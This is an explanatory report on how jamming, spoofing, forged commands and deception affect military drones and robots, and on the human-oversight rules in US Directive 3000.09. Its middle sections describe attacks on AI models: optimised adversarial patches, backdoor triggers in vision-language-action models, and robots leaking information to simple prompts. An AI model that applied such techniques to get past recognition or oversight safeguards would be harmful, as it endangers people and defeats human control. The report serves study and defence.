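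The journalists credit the new antennas, and the timing supports this. But they did not know the intended targets and compared different places in different years, so better target selection could explain part of the change. Accuracy also fell slightly between May and July, which they think may reflect Ukrainian adaptation.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one reports the wrong position, and the robot carries on as normal. If its operator has told it to stay inside an area, it may leave that area while its log shows it inside. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, warns that errors in perception spread in this way to a robot's plans and actions.

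Spoofing is harder than jamming because the false signals need convincing timing, content and strength. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone, which descended because its receiver wrongly indicated that it was climbing. There is much weaker evidence that Iran used spoofing to capture an American stealth drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had spoofed the drone into landing, but GPS World thought the claim might be unfounded because such an attack would be so complex. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which an enemy cannot easily imitate but may be able to record and rebroadcast.

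A robot can often detect jamming or spoofing from its satellite receiver's measurements. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined measurements of total incoming power and satellite signal quality from cheap commercial receivers. Jamming generally raises the power and lowers the quality, while a building or hillside that blocks the sky lowers the quality without adding power. Extra power without a drop in signal quality suggests spoofing. A robot that detects spoofing can stop using its receiver, but it then needs another way to find its position.

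### Navigating without satellites

Inertial sensors measure a robot's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate how far it has moved and in which direction. Radio interference cannot affect them, but their estimates drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after time t is ½bt². With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the robot is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The National Academies describe inertial and satellite positioning as complementary, because inertial errors build up slowly while satellite errors fluctuate quickly. Inertial sensors can therefore cover a short gap in satellite positioning, but a cheap set cannot guide a drone on a long flight by itself.

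Cameras can correct the drift. One method, visual odometry, estimates movement from how the ground shifts between frames, but its errors also accumulate. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, because too few ground features were visible from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

The other method compares the view with stored images of the terrain, which gives an actual position. Ukraine's long-range drones do this on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, across a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide. Russia has started doing the same with its Geran drones, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

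Visual navigation depends on landmarks, which fog, snow, open water and heavy shelling can hide or change. Defenders can also interfere with it. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president has warned that the country may have to turn off the lights on roads and highways if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. The article also reports the adviser's claim that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.

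Cameras and inertial sensors can help a drone determine its position, but they do not provide the precise time that satellites broadcast and that some frequency-hopping radios use to stay synchronized. They also do not protect the operator's link, so a drone that can locate itself may still be unable to receive an order to turn back.

### Four responses in Ukraine

**Changing frequencies.** When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut it off from its operators. The company told CSIS that it had built the drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, which were modelled on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Newer aircraft can change frequency. In 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT surveillance drone, which used frequency hopping and stronger links, kept working on a Ukrainian test range while seven powerful jammers ran at once.

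Such radios cost more, and a new frequency helps only until the enemy's jammers cover it. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that friendly jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Sofia and colleagues still list trials of jamming-resistant links among the tasks for 2026 and 2027, which suggests that methods from civilian networks have not yet been shown to work here.

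**Relays.** A relay is a second drone or a mast that passes the signal on. It can get the signal past hills and shortens the distance each transmission must cover. In the worked example, a 1 W relay 1 km from the drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 24 dB to 4 dB. But a relay drone is one more aircraft to buy, fly and protect, and any relay's receiver becomes a target. CSIS found that relays were not always available or reliable at the front. Satellite internet can also carry the signal over long distances, but a private company may control it. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that disruptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down Russian drones in October 2026.

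**Fibre-optic cable.** The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries commands and video instead of radio. Radio jamming has no effect on this link, so the pilot keeps full control until impact. Of the four responses, this one best preserves human control.

Fibre-optic control adds weight and limits a drone's range and reliability. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported in January that the spool weighed more than a kilogram and that most units flew 15 to 25 km. Soldiers complained of shortages and defects, and one crew drove out several times under fire to deliver drones that turned out not to work. Makers wind bare fibre on mostly home-made machines, and a single kink can ruin a spool.

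One popular model carries 1 kg and costs about $2,000 with a thermal camera, according to Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it*. It cruises at 60 km/h for 21 minutes, just long enough to use up its 20 km of cable. That leaves almost no time to circle while the pilot checks a distant target.

In January 2026, an official estimated that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of drones along the whole front. By September, they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the front-wide share may be lower.

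**Onboard guidance for the last stretch.** The pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a target on the screen and locks on. Software then finishes the attack even if jamming cuts the link, as in the Switchblade 600. This works well against the small jammers around tanks and guns, because the pilot can lock on from outside their range. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an on-screen message that changes from "Aim" to "Attacking" at lock-on.

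The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100, and pilots need a day or less of training. The more serious drawback is that nobody can call off the strike once the drone loses its link to the pilot. The drone also depends on software that recognises the target by its appearance, and an enemy may be able to fool that software.

### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

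CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Bondar collected the figures in interviews, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. The study describes a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges allow for a 3.5- to eightfold one. It also says one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine, which fits a success rate of about 11% before and above 50% after.

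Agreement among interviewees is weaker evidence than a trial, because some of them make the systems and units may save guided drones for large targets, which are easier to hit. The evidence also depends on what counts as success. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a guided drone may hit a tank without destroying it.

The success rate without guidance also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, steered through an onboard camera, usually succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, cites an increase from 30–50% to around 80% with guidance. If the 30–50% describes skilled pilots, guidance roughly doubles their success rate and helps beginners far more. This fits the CSIS finding that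 guidance makes the pilot's skill matter less.

Sources disagree on whether AI drones can hit moving targets. Makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 km/h. In September 2025, six months after the CSIS study appeared, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

By July 2026, the technology was in wide use. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones received it on a large scale in 2025. Larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and began striking Russian supply convoys that spring. Axe thinks the technology largely solved the jamming problem, but gives no hit rate to compare with those from 2025. Older rates may also go out of date quickly. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports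 that Ukraine's FP-1 long-range drone went through "a long and steep decline" in effectiveness before showing signs of recovery.

In 2025, CSIS found that drones in Ukraine did not yet carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can now do so, and that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She does not show that those drones chose their own targets.

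### Forged and blocked commands

A remote stop command is a safeguard for an armed robot, but an enemy can also attack it. An enemy who can forge the command can halt a whole fleet, and one who can block it can prevent operators from stopping a malfunctioning weapon. Forged permission to attack would be worse. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), a survey, lists injecting false messages into military data links among the threats designers should expect.

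The standard defence against forgery is authentication. Before a mission, the ground station and the robot receive the same secret key. The ground station uses the key and each command to calculate a short code, called a tag, which it sends with the command. The robot repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match. With a 64-bit tag, a random guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right.

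A valid tag does not show that a command is new, because an enemy can record a real command and send it again later. *Cybersecurity of High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2025), a study of aircraft that carry communications equipment at high altitude, describes these replay attacks on commands, GPS signals and video, where old footage replaces the live picture. The usual remedy is to number each message and include the number in the tag calculation, so that the robot can reject any message whose number it has already seen.

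These methods are old and well understood, but not every drone uses them. MAVLink, an open protocol common on small drones, had no message signing in its first version. The second version supports signing but does not require it. Even large military aircraft have sometimes lacked such protections. In 2009, American forces found that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from Predator drones, which sent it unencrypted. The interception did not let the militants steer the aircraft.

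Authentication does not help a command get through. In the worked example, an authenticated order to stop would arrive 250 times weaker than the noise. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the robot will do when it receives no commands.

### Flaws in commercial robots

Police forces and armies also buy commercial robots, which can have security flaws. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service. Later that year they disclosed a flaw in how several newer Unitree models set up their wireless connection. The affected models included two humanoids and the Go2, which Nottinghamshire Police in England had been testing. The robots all used the same built-in keys, so anyone who learned the keys could take full control of any of them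 within Bluetooth range. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby.

The robots used encryption, but it relied on a secret shared by every machine, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had it for all of them. The danger is greater for an armed force because the enemy will eventually get hold of a robot and be able to take it apart.

### What a captured robot gives away

Engineers can take their time studying captured hardware. Militarnyi reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence published a list of 37 foreign electronic components, 28 of them American, in Russia's Kometa navigation units. Such a list can help governments tighten export controls. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software.

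Some Ukrainian drones have safeguards in case of capture. The VGI-9 guidance system requires a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who finds the drone cannot use its targeting functions without the code. Encryption also protects stored software, as long as the key is stored separately. But a robot must decrypt its software to run it, so one that comes down with its power still on may be easier to examine. Designers can make a robot erase its keys when someone opens the case, but a hard landing could also trigger the erasure and leave a working robot useless.

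Robots that run language models may give away information more easily. Perlo and colleagues note that commercial robots have disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. If a military robot's model can access its orders or the positions of friendly troops, a captor might be able to learn them without breaking any encryption.

Some robots will be captured, so designers also try to limit what an enemy can learn from each one. If every robot has its own key, the army can cancel the key of a lost machine and keep using the rest. Digital signatures offer stronger protection. The ground station signs each command with a private key that it never shares, and each robot carries only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. An enemy who extracts the public key from a captured robot therefore cannot use it to send orders to the others.

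## Deceiving cameras and AI models

A digital signature can confirm that an order came from the right ground station, but nothing similar protects what a camera sees. The enemy controls part of the scene in front of the robot and can paint, cover, imitate or rearrange objects in it. Drones that navigate by landmarks, lock on to a truck or search for targets by themselves all rely on AI models that recognise objects in images. An enemy can sometimes fool these models without interfering with the radio link or the software.

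### Three causes of misrecognition

A recognition model learns from labelled images and works best on scenes that resemble them. Smoke, snow, mud and battle damage can cause errors without any attempt to deceive the model, because they change how a vehicle looks and few training images show, for example, a burnt-out tank. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated fog, rain, snow and changes of light to aerial photographs of cars. Their detector's mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both missed cars and false detections, fell from 56% to 34% before they attacked it.

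Ordinary deception, such as camouflage and decoys, is much older than AI and also works on human observers. Camouflage hides a real target, while a decoy imitates one. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage, which disguises a vehicle in infrared as well as visible light. The vehicles are generally easy to see in these close-up pictures, but the types are hard to tell apart because six of the seven share features such as a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. The set includes the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, so confusing two types could make a friendly tank a target.

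An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an AI model misread it. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave the example of an altered stop sign that people could still read easily but a model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

A good decoy will probably fool both the operator and the software. Adversarial patterns usually fool only the software, because they tend to look strange to people. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage clothing meant to defeat drones, notes that existing patterns are hard to use in the field because people easily spot them. An operator watching the video might see an oddly painted truck where the software reports an empty road. The operator can catch this error only if the video link works and they are willing to doubt the software.

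### Decoys and base rates

Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It detects 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It will flag 19 real targets (0.95 × 20) and about 20 other objects (0.02 × 980 = 19.6). Because real targets are rare, only about half of the flagged objects are real targets, even though both error rates look low.

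If the enemy also sets out 100 decoys, and each has a 90% chance of fooling the software, the software will flag about 90 more objects. The share of flagged objects that are real then falls to about 15%.

| Situation | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Decoys flagged | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 19 | 19.6 | 0 | 49% |
| 100 decoys | 19 | 19.6 | 90 | 15% |
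| 100 decoys, ordinary false alarms cut tenfold | 19 | 2 | 90 | 17% |
| 100 decoys that fool the software 30% of the time | 19 | 19.6 | 30 | 28% |

If a unit fired 19 munitions at randomly chosen flagged objects, it would hit about nine real targets without the decoys and about three with them. Making the software ten times better on ordinary objects would barely help. Training it to recognise decoys would help much more, but only until the enemy built better decoys.

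However, the share of real targets does not measure the harm. A strike on an inflatable tank wastes a munition, but the 20 ordinary false alarms may be tractors or buses with people inside. The enemy's use of decoys does not change the number of these ordinary false alarms.

### How an adversarial example works

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which change to an image would do the most damage. The standard formula is:

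maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer, f is the model and δ is the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. ε limits the size of the change. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 levels, which most people would not notice. The formula is a case of worst-case risk in which the enemy chooses among the permitted changes.

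The attacker works out how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image contains so many values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. If changing each value moved the model's score by only 0.00001, changing them all in the harmful direction would move it by nearly 2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

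An enemy who paints a truck cannot adjust individual pixels in a drone's camera image. An attack with a printed patch therefore has different limits. The attacker may use any colour a printer can reproduce, but only inside the patch.

### Why physical attacks are harder

A patch on a truck has to work without the attacker knowing where the camera will be. It may look large or small, tilted or flat, sunlit or shaded. Attackers therefore maximise an average over many simulated views:

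maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, δ)), y)

Each t is one random combination of distance, angle, light and printing error. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

Distance matters because it blurs fine detail. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied a decal 2 metres wide with 256 dots along each side. Each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of the scene, so about seven dots (256 × 0.056 / 2) merged across its width, and the decal was only about 36 pixels across. At twice the height, it would be about 18 pixels across unless the drone had a zoom lens.

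A pattern that must work in every view is also less effective in each one. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle, road and so on. When they designed a separate pattern for each of 24 overhead images, with no restriction on colours, the model stopped recognising 47% of the vehicle pixels that the pattern didn't cover. With a single pattern for all vehicles and views, the figure was only 6.5%, and with a printable version it was 3%. Success on one photograph is therefore poor evidence of how well a painted vehicle could deceive a model.

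### Two tests with printed patches

In the study's simulations, the printable decal's success against the segmentation model depended heavily on the viewpoint. From nearly overhead, it succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it succeeded 29% of the time when the camera pointed almost straight down and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Success rates varied less with lighting, from 11% to 17%.

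The decal did much worse against object detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with a control object of the same size that was not optimised to deceive. Across four detectors, the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the control's success rate. Between half and nine-tenths of the decal's apparent effect came simply from having an object on the vehicle.

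The researchers then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed 24 pairs of scenes, with and without it. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance matched the heights in the simulation, scaled to the size of the toys. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs even with the decal on. The decal's only success came from closer than the simulated range. If its true success rate were 13.3%, it would fail 21 times in a row only 5% of the time, so the researchers give 13.3% as an upper bound. The simulation had predicted a rate just below that, 12.1%, for views from nearly overhead, so the test was too small to show whether the decal never works in the physical world or only works rarely.

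Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. Toy vehicles are common in this research because they are cheap and easy to photograph. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) simulates a car from 1,440 viewpoints, at eight elevations and every two degrees around it, but its real-world tests also use 1:24-scale models.

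Woo and Lee describe tests on real cars. The patches were sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, or strips on the ground around the car. One camera was about 40 metres up, and the other was on a drone at about 60 metres. In digital tests, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that a car was present by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. At the 40-metre site, it cut the detector's confidence by between 66% and 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one case and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors of placement and perspective disrupt the strips, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

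These results look stronger than those from the toy vehicles, but they are confidence scores, and a lower score does not always mean that the detector misses the car. Woo and Lee also credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the figures may not be new. In the digital tests, covering a roof with a random pattern lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 6%. By that measure, most of the drop came from covering the roof, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the optimised patterns.

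In both studies, the attackers had full knowledge of the detector they were trying to fool. An enemy without that knowledge would probably do worse. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, a decal designed against one segmentation model beat the control by 15.2 percentage points on that model but by only 3.2 points on a closely related one.

### GARD and SABER

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists tools that the programme's researchers released for anyone to use, including a testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches.

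GARD has ended. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He called the defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures for how well they worked.

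DARPA launched its current programme on the subject, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. GARD concentrated on defending models, while SABER sends a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack whole machines. In a presentation to potential contractors, the programme manager, Bastian (2025), describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle tries to cross terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a small helicopter drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission.

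The red team may combine physical objects, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. In the drone exercise, it can use electronic warfare to cut off or hijack human control and manipulate sensor data to redirect the drone. Adding autonomy to survive jamming therefore gives the enemy something else to attack.

Bastian also defines a score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θp × P + θt × T + θc × C)

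P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed to 40% of normal, R is about 2.1. A better attack that cuts the speed to 20% of normal raises R to 2.5, an increase of 17%. The programme's targets are an increase of at least 20% by the third of four experiments in each exercise and 40% by the last. Cheap, quick attacks score higher, which makes sense because an enemy has to produce them in wartime. But a rising score shows only that the attackers have improved, not whether anyone can fix the weaknesses they found.

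In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from.

### What is known about systems in service

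Very little evidence about fielded military systems is public. According to DARPA's *SABER*, adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

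The lack of public cases does not show that the weapons are safe. An army has little reason to announce that paint can defeat its drones, and an enemy who finds a working pattern will want to keep it secret. Kitware says many AI-enabled platforms remain vulnerable, but the company earns money by looking for vulnerabilities.

Keeping a model secret gives some protection, because attacks often transfer poorly to models the attacker has not seen. That protection weakens once the enemy captures a drone and extracts its software. Armies can also use adversarial patterns to find weaknesses in their own models before an enemy does. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns that use fixed color palettes and look more like real camouflage, partly so that armed forces can test their own detectors. For Europe, Sofia and colleagues list an open robustness benchmark,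 which would allow shared tests, among the tasks for 2027 to 2029.

Based on public evidence, unfamiliar conditions, camouflage and decoys are probably a more immediate danger to recognition software than adversarial patterns. They require no knowledge of the model and don't depend on a camera capturing a printed pattern accurately.

### Vision-language-action models

SABER's exercises concern discriminative AI, meaning models that label or sort their inputs, so they do not cover every kind of AI that a future robot might use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes large language models and other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

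Vision-language-action models belong to that excluded group. These models turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red crate on the truck", into movements. A conventional robot has separate software for recognising objects, planning a route and driving the motors. Engineers can inspect what passes between these parts, such as the label "truck, 80%", and block an action if the identification is doubtful. A vision-language-action model may provide no such label, in which case a deceptive image can change how the robot moves without producing a misidentification that anyone could notice.

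In their survey of embodied AI safety, Li and colleagues describe attacks that alter the images a robot receives, the wording of its instructions, or both. Some altered images make a robot freeze whatever its instructions are. An enemy could use such an image to halt a supply robot in the open.

An attacker can also tamper with a model during training to plant a backdoor, so that the robot behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. One attack in the survey uses a visual trigger to make a robot open its gripper. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because testers do not know what the trigger looks like. Developers often reuse the same image encoder, the component that converts pictures into numbers, so one corrupted encoder can spread a backdoor to many different robots.

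Most of the surveyed attacks on these models ran in simulation, many on LIBERO, a benchmark of object-handling tasks. A few studies used real robots, and one of them found failures that simulation had missed. None of this shows how an armed robot would behave. But the survey also cites evidence that the performance of models with high scores on standard benchmarks can collapse after minor changes to the scene or the wording of a task. Combat conditions may therefore cause such models to fail even without a sophisticated attack.

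Shrestha and colleagues give a small example of how language-guided vision can fail. One of the models they tested, CLIPSeg, finds whatever a written description names. A plain marking, with no adversarial design, defeated it in about a third of cases. When they described the target as "a vehicle seen from above", it found no vehicle well enough for them to test an attack. CLIPSeg does not control a robot, but vision-language-action models can use related image encoders.

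### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. In the earlier notation, with θ now standing for the model's internal settings, the developer solves:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training finds the worst permitted change to each training image and adjusts the model to cope with it. In a widely cited 2018 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues did this with small photographs of ten kinds of object. A strong attack reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to 3.5%, while the adversarially trained model kept 45.8%. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also took several times as much computing, because each step required a search for the worst change.

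An army would therefore accept more everyday mistakes in return for protection against an attack that might never come, and the model would still fail more than half the time under attack. The protection also works mainly against the kinds of change used in training. A model trained to resist faint noise may still fail on a large printed patch.

Developers can easily overestimate a defence by testing it with a weak attack. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one segmentation model beat the control by only 0.2 percentage points, which made the model look almost immune. After they fixed their method of searching for a pattern, the attack beat the control by 5.6 points on the same model.

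The survey's tables of defences list each method's target model and dataset but no measured benefit, so they do not help a buyer choose between methods.

### Several kinds of sensor

A painted pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not show up in a thermal image, and a plywood tank has no warm engine for a thermal camera to detect. Suppose the drone in the decoy example also carries a thermal camera, and the software flags an object only if both cameras identify it as a target. Assume the thermal camera confirms 95% of the real targets that the first camera flagged, 10% of the ordinary false alarms and 20% of the decoys. The software then flags about 18 real targets, two other objects and 18 decoys. The share of flagged objects that are real rises from 15% to 47%, but the software misses about one more real target.

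These figures are illustrative, and the gain is smaller if the same trick fools both sensors. For example, a decoy can contain a heater, and multispectral camouflage works in several wavelength bands. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which one garment, with separate patterns for visible light and heat, deceived both kinds of camera at once.

If the software flags a target only when both sensors agree, an enemy can hide a real tank by fooling either one. If one sensor is enough, a decoy has to fool only one. A commander who mainly fears striking the wrong thing should require both to agree, even though this makes real targets easier to hide. Extra sensors also add weight, cost and power use, which are hard to justify on a small single-use drone.

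### Uncertainty and declining to decide

Recognition software usually gives each object a confidence score and reports only objects that score above a threshold. In examples from Shrestha and colleagues, a simulated decal lowered a detector's scores for vehicles from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just low enough that it stopped reporting them. Software that marked objects with scores in that range as doubtful, instead of leaving them out, would still have reported those vehicles, but it would also have flagged many rocks and sheds as possible vehicles.

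Disagreement among different models is another sign of uncertainty. In the same study, at the angles the decal was designed for, its success rate varied from 1% on one model to 88% on another, so an image that deceived one model would often have left others unaffected. The most vulnerable model performed poorly even without a decal, cleanly locating only 27% of the vehicles. Running five models takes roughly five times as much computing as running one, which may be more than the small computer on a cheap drone can handle.

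Uncertainty estimates should work better against smoke and snow than against a good decoy. An unfamiliar scene may lower the models' confidence scores or make the models disagree, but a decoy imitates something they were trained to recognize, so they may all misidentify it with high confidence.

An estimate is useful only if it changes what the robot does. One option is for the robot to refer doubtful objects to a person. In the single-camera decoy example, suppose the software refers 60% of the decoys and false alarms it would otherwise have flagged, along with 20% of the real targets. It then flags about 59 objects, of which 26% are real, and refers about 70 to the operator. Reviewing those at half a minute each would take the operator 35 minutes, and the real targets among them might have moved by then.

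Referring doubtful objects to a human operator also requires a working link. If a drone holds its fire on these objects whenever the link is down, an enemy who jams the link can protect real vehicles by making them look doubtful.

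## What the rules on human oversight require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main policy on how much American forces' weapons may do without an operator. The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15 in the 2012 original, according to Breaking Defense. Because the directive is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Requirements for the design

The central requirement in the Department of Defense text, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Because it refers to commanders as well as operators, some of the judgment can come from an officer who plans the mission but does not operate the weapon.

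| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon must complete engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator | How long the period and how large the area may be |
| Status display | Trained operators must get transparent feedback on the system's status and be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the machine's | What the display must show when the link is poor |
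| Switching on and off | Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions | Whether these must work after launch |
| Interference | The weapon needs cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause | What level of risk is acceptable |
| Enemy action | Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts | Which countermeasures to test |
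| Lost communications | There is no separate requirement | What the weapon should do |

The limits on time and area are the most concrete of these requirements, because a tester can check whether a munition stayed inside its area. The one on enemy action calls for tests against "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so someone still has to choose which enemy actions to include, as with the worst-case formula.

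The directive's requirement for a procedure to deactivate functions is weak, because a switch that the crew uses before take-off could satisfy it. The directive's definitions require the ability to end an engagement only for operator-supervised weapons. For weapons with AI, the department's ethical principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. That is closer to a recall command, but the principle does not cover how the command would reach a weapon whose link is down.

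### What the directive requires when the link fails

The directive mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure". It therefore treats a lost link as a hazard for designers to manage, like a coding error, and does not require the weapon to stop.

The limits on time and area fill part of the gap. Suppose a commander authorises a munition to hunt for air-defence radars in a 5-by-5-kilometre area for 40 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after 15. The munition is still within its limits, so it may continue if the department has approved it as an autonomous weapon. After 40 minutes, or if the wind carries it out of the area, it can no longer attack as the commander intended. It must then ask the operator or end the engagement, and with the link cut it can only end it. This safeguard fails if spoofing makes the munition miscalculate its position.

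A commander who wants the munition to break off as soon as it loses contact can make a working link a condition of the mission. The directive covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" as well as time and area. But this works only if the commander chooses that condition and the designers have built the munition to obey it.

The 2012 version explicitly required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it be unable to select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause, but its definitions preserve much of the effect. A weapon designed to start choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous and normally needs approval from senior officials.

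### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve fielding.

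At the development stage, the officials must verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that it will stay within its limits of time and area, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and test plans that account for enemy action. Before the weapon is fielded, the training, controls and tactics must have been demonstrated, the legal review must be complete, and a system must be in place to monitor changes in how and where forces use the weapon.

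Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a new version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In a war like Ukraine's, where both sides change their jammers and software within weeks, officials could often have to decide whether an update needs a new review, and developers have an incentive to describe each update as minor.

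The Congressional Research Service describes the review as applying to both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but the directive exempts most of the latter. The exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones, such as a loitering munition that attacks only what its operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, such as Phalanx on a warship
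- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include a jammer that finds and disrupts drones by itself

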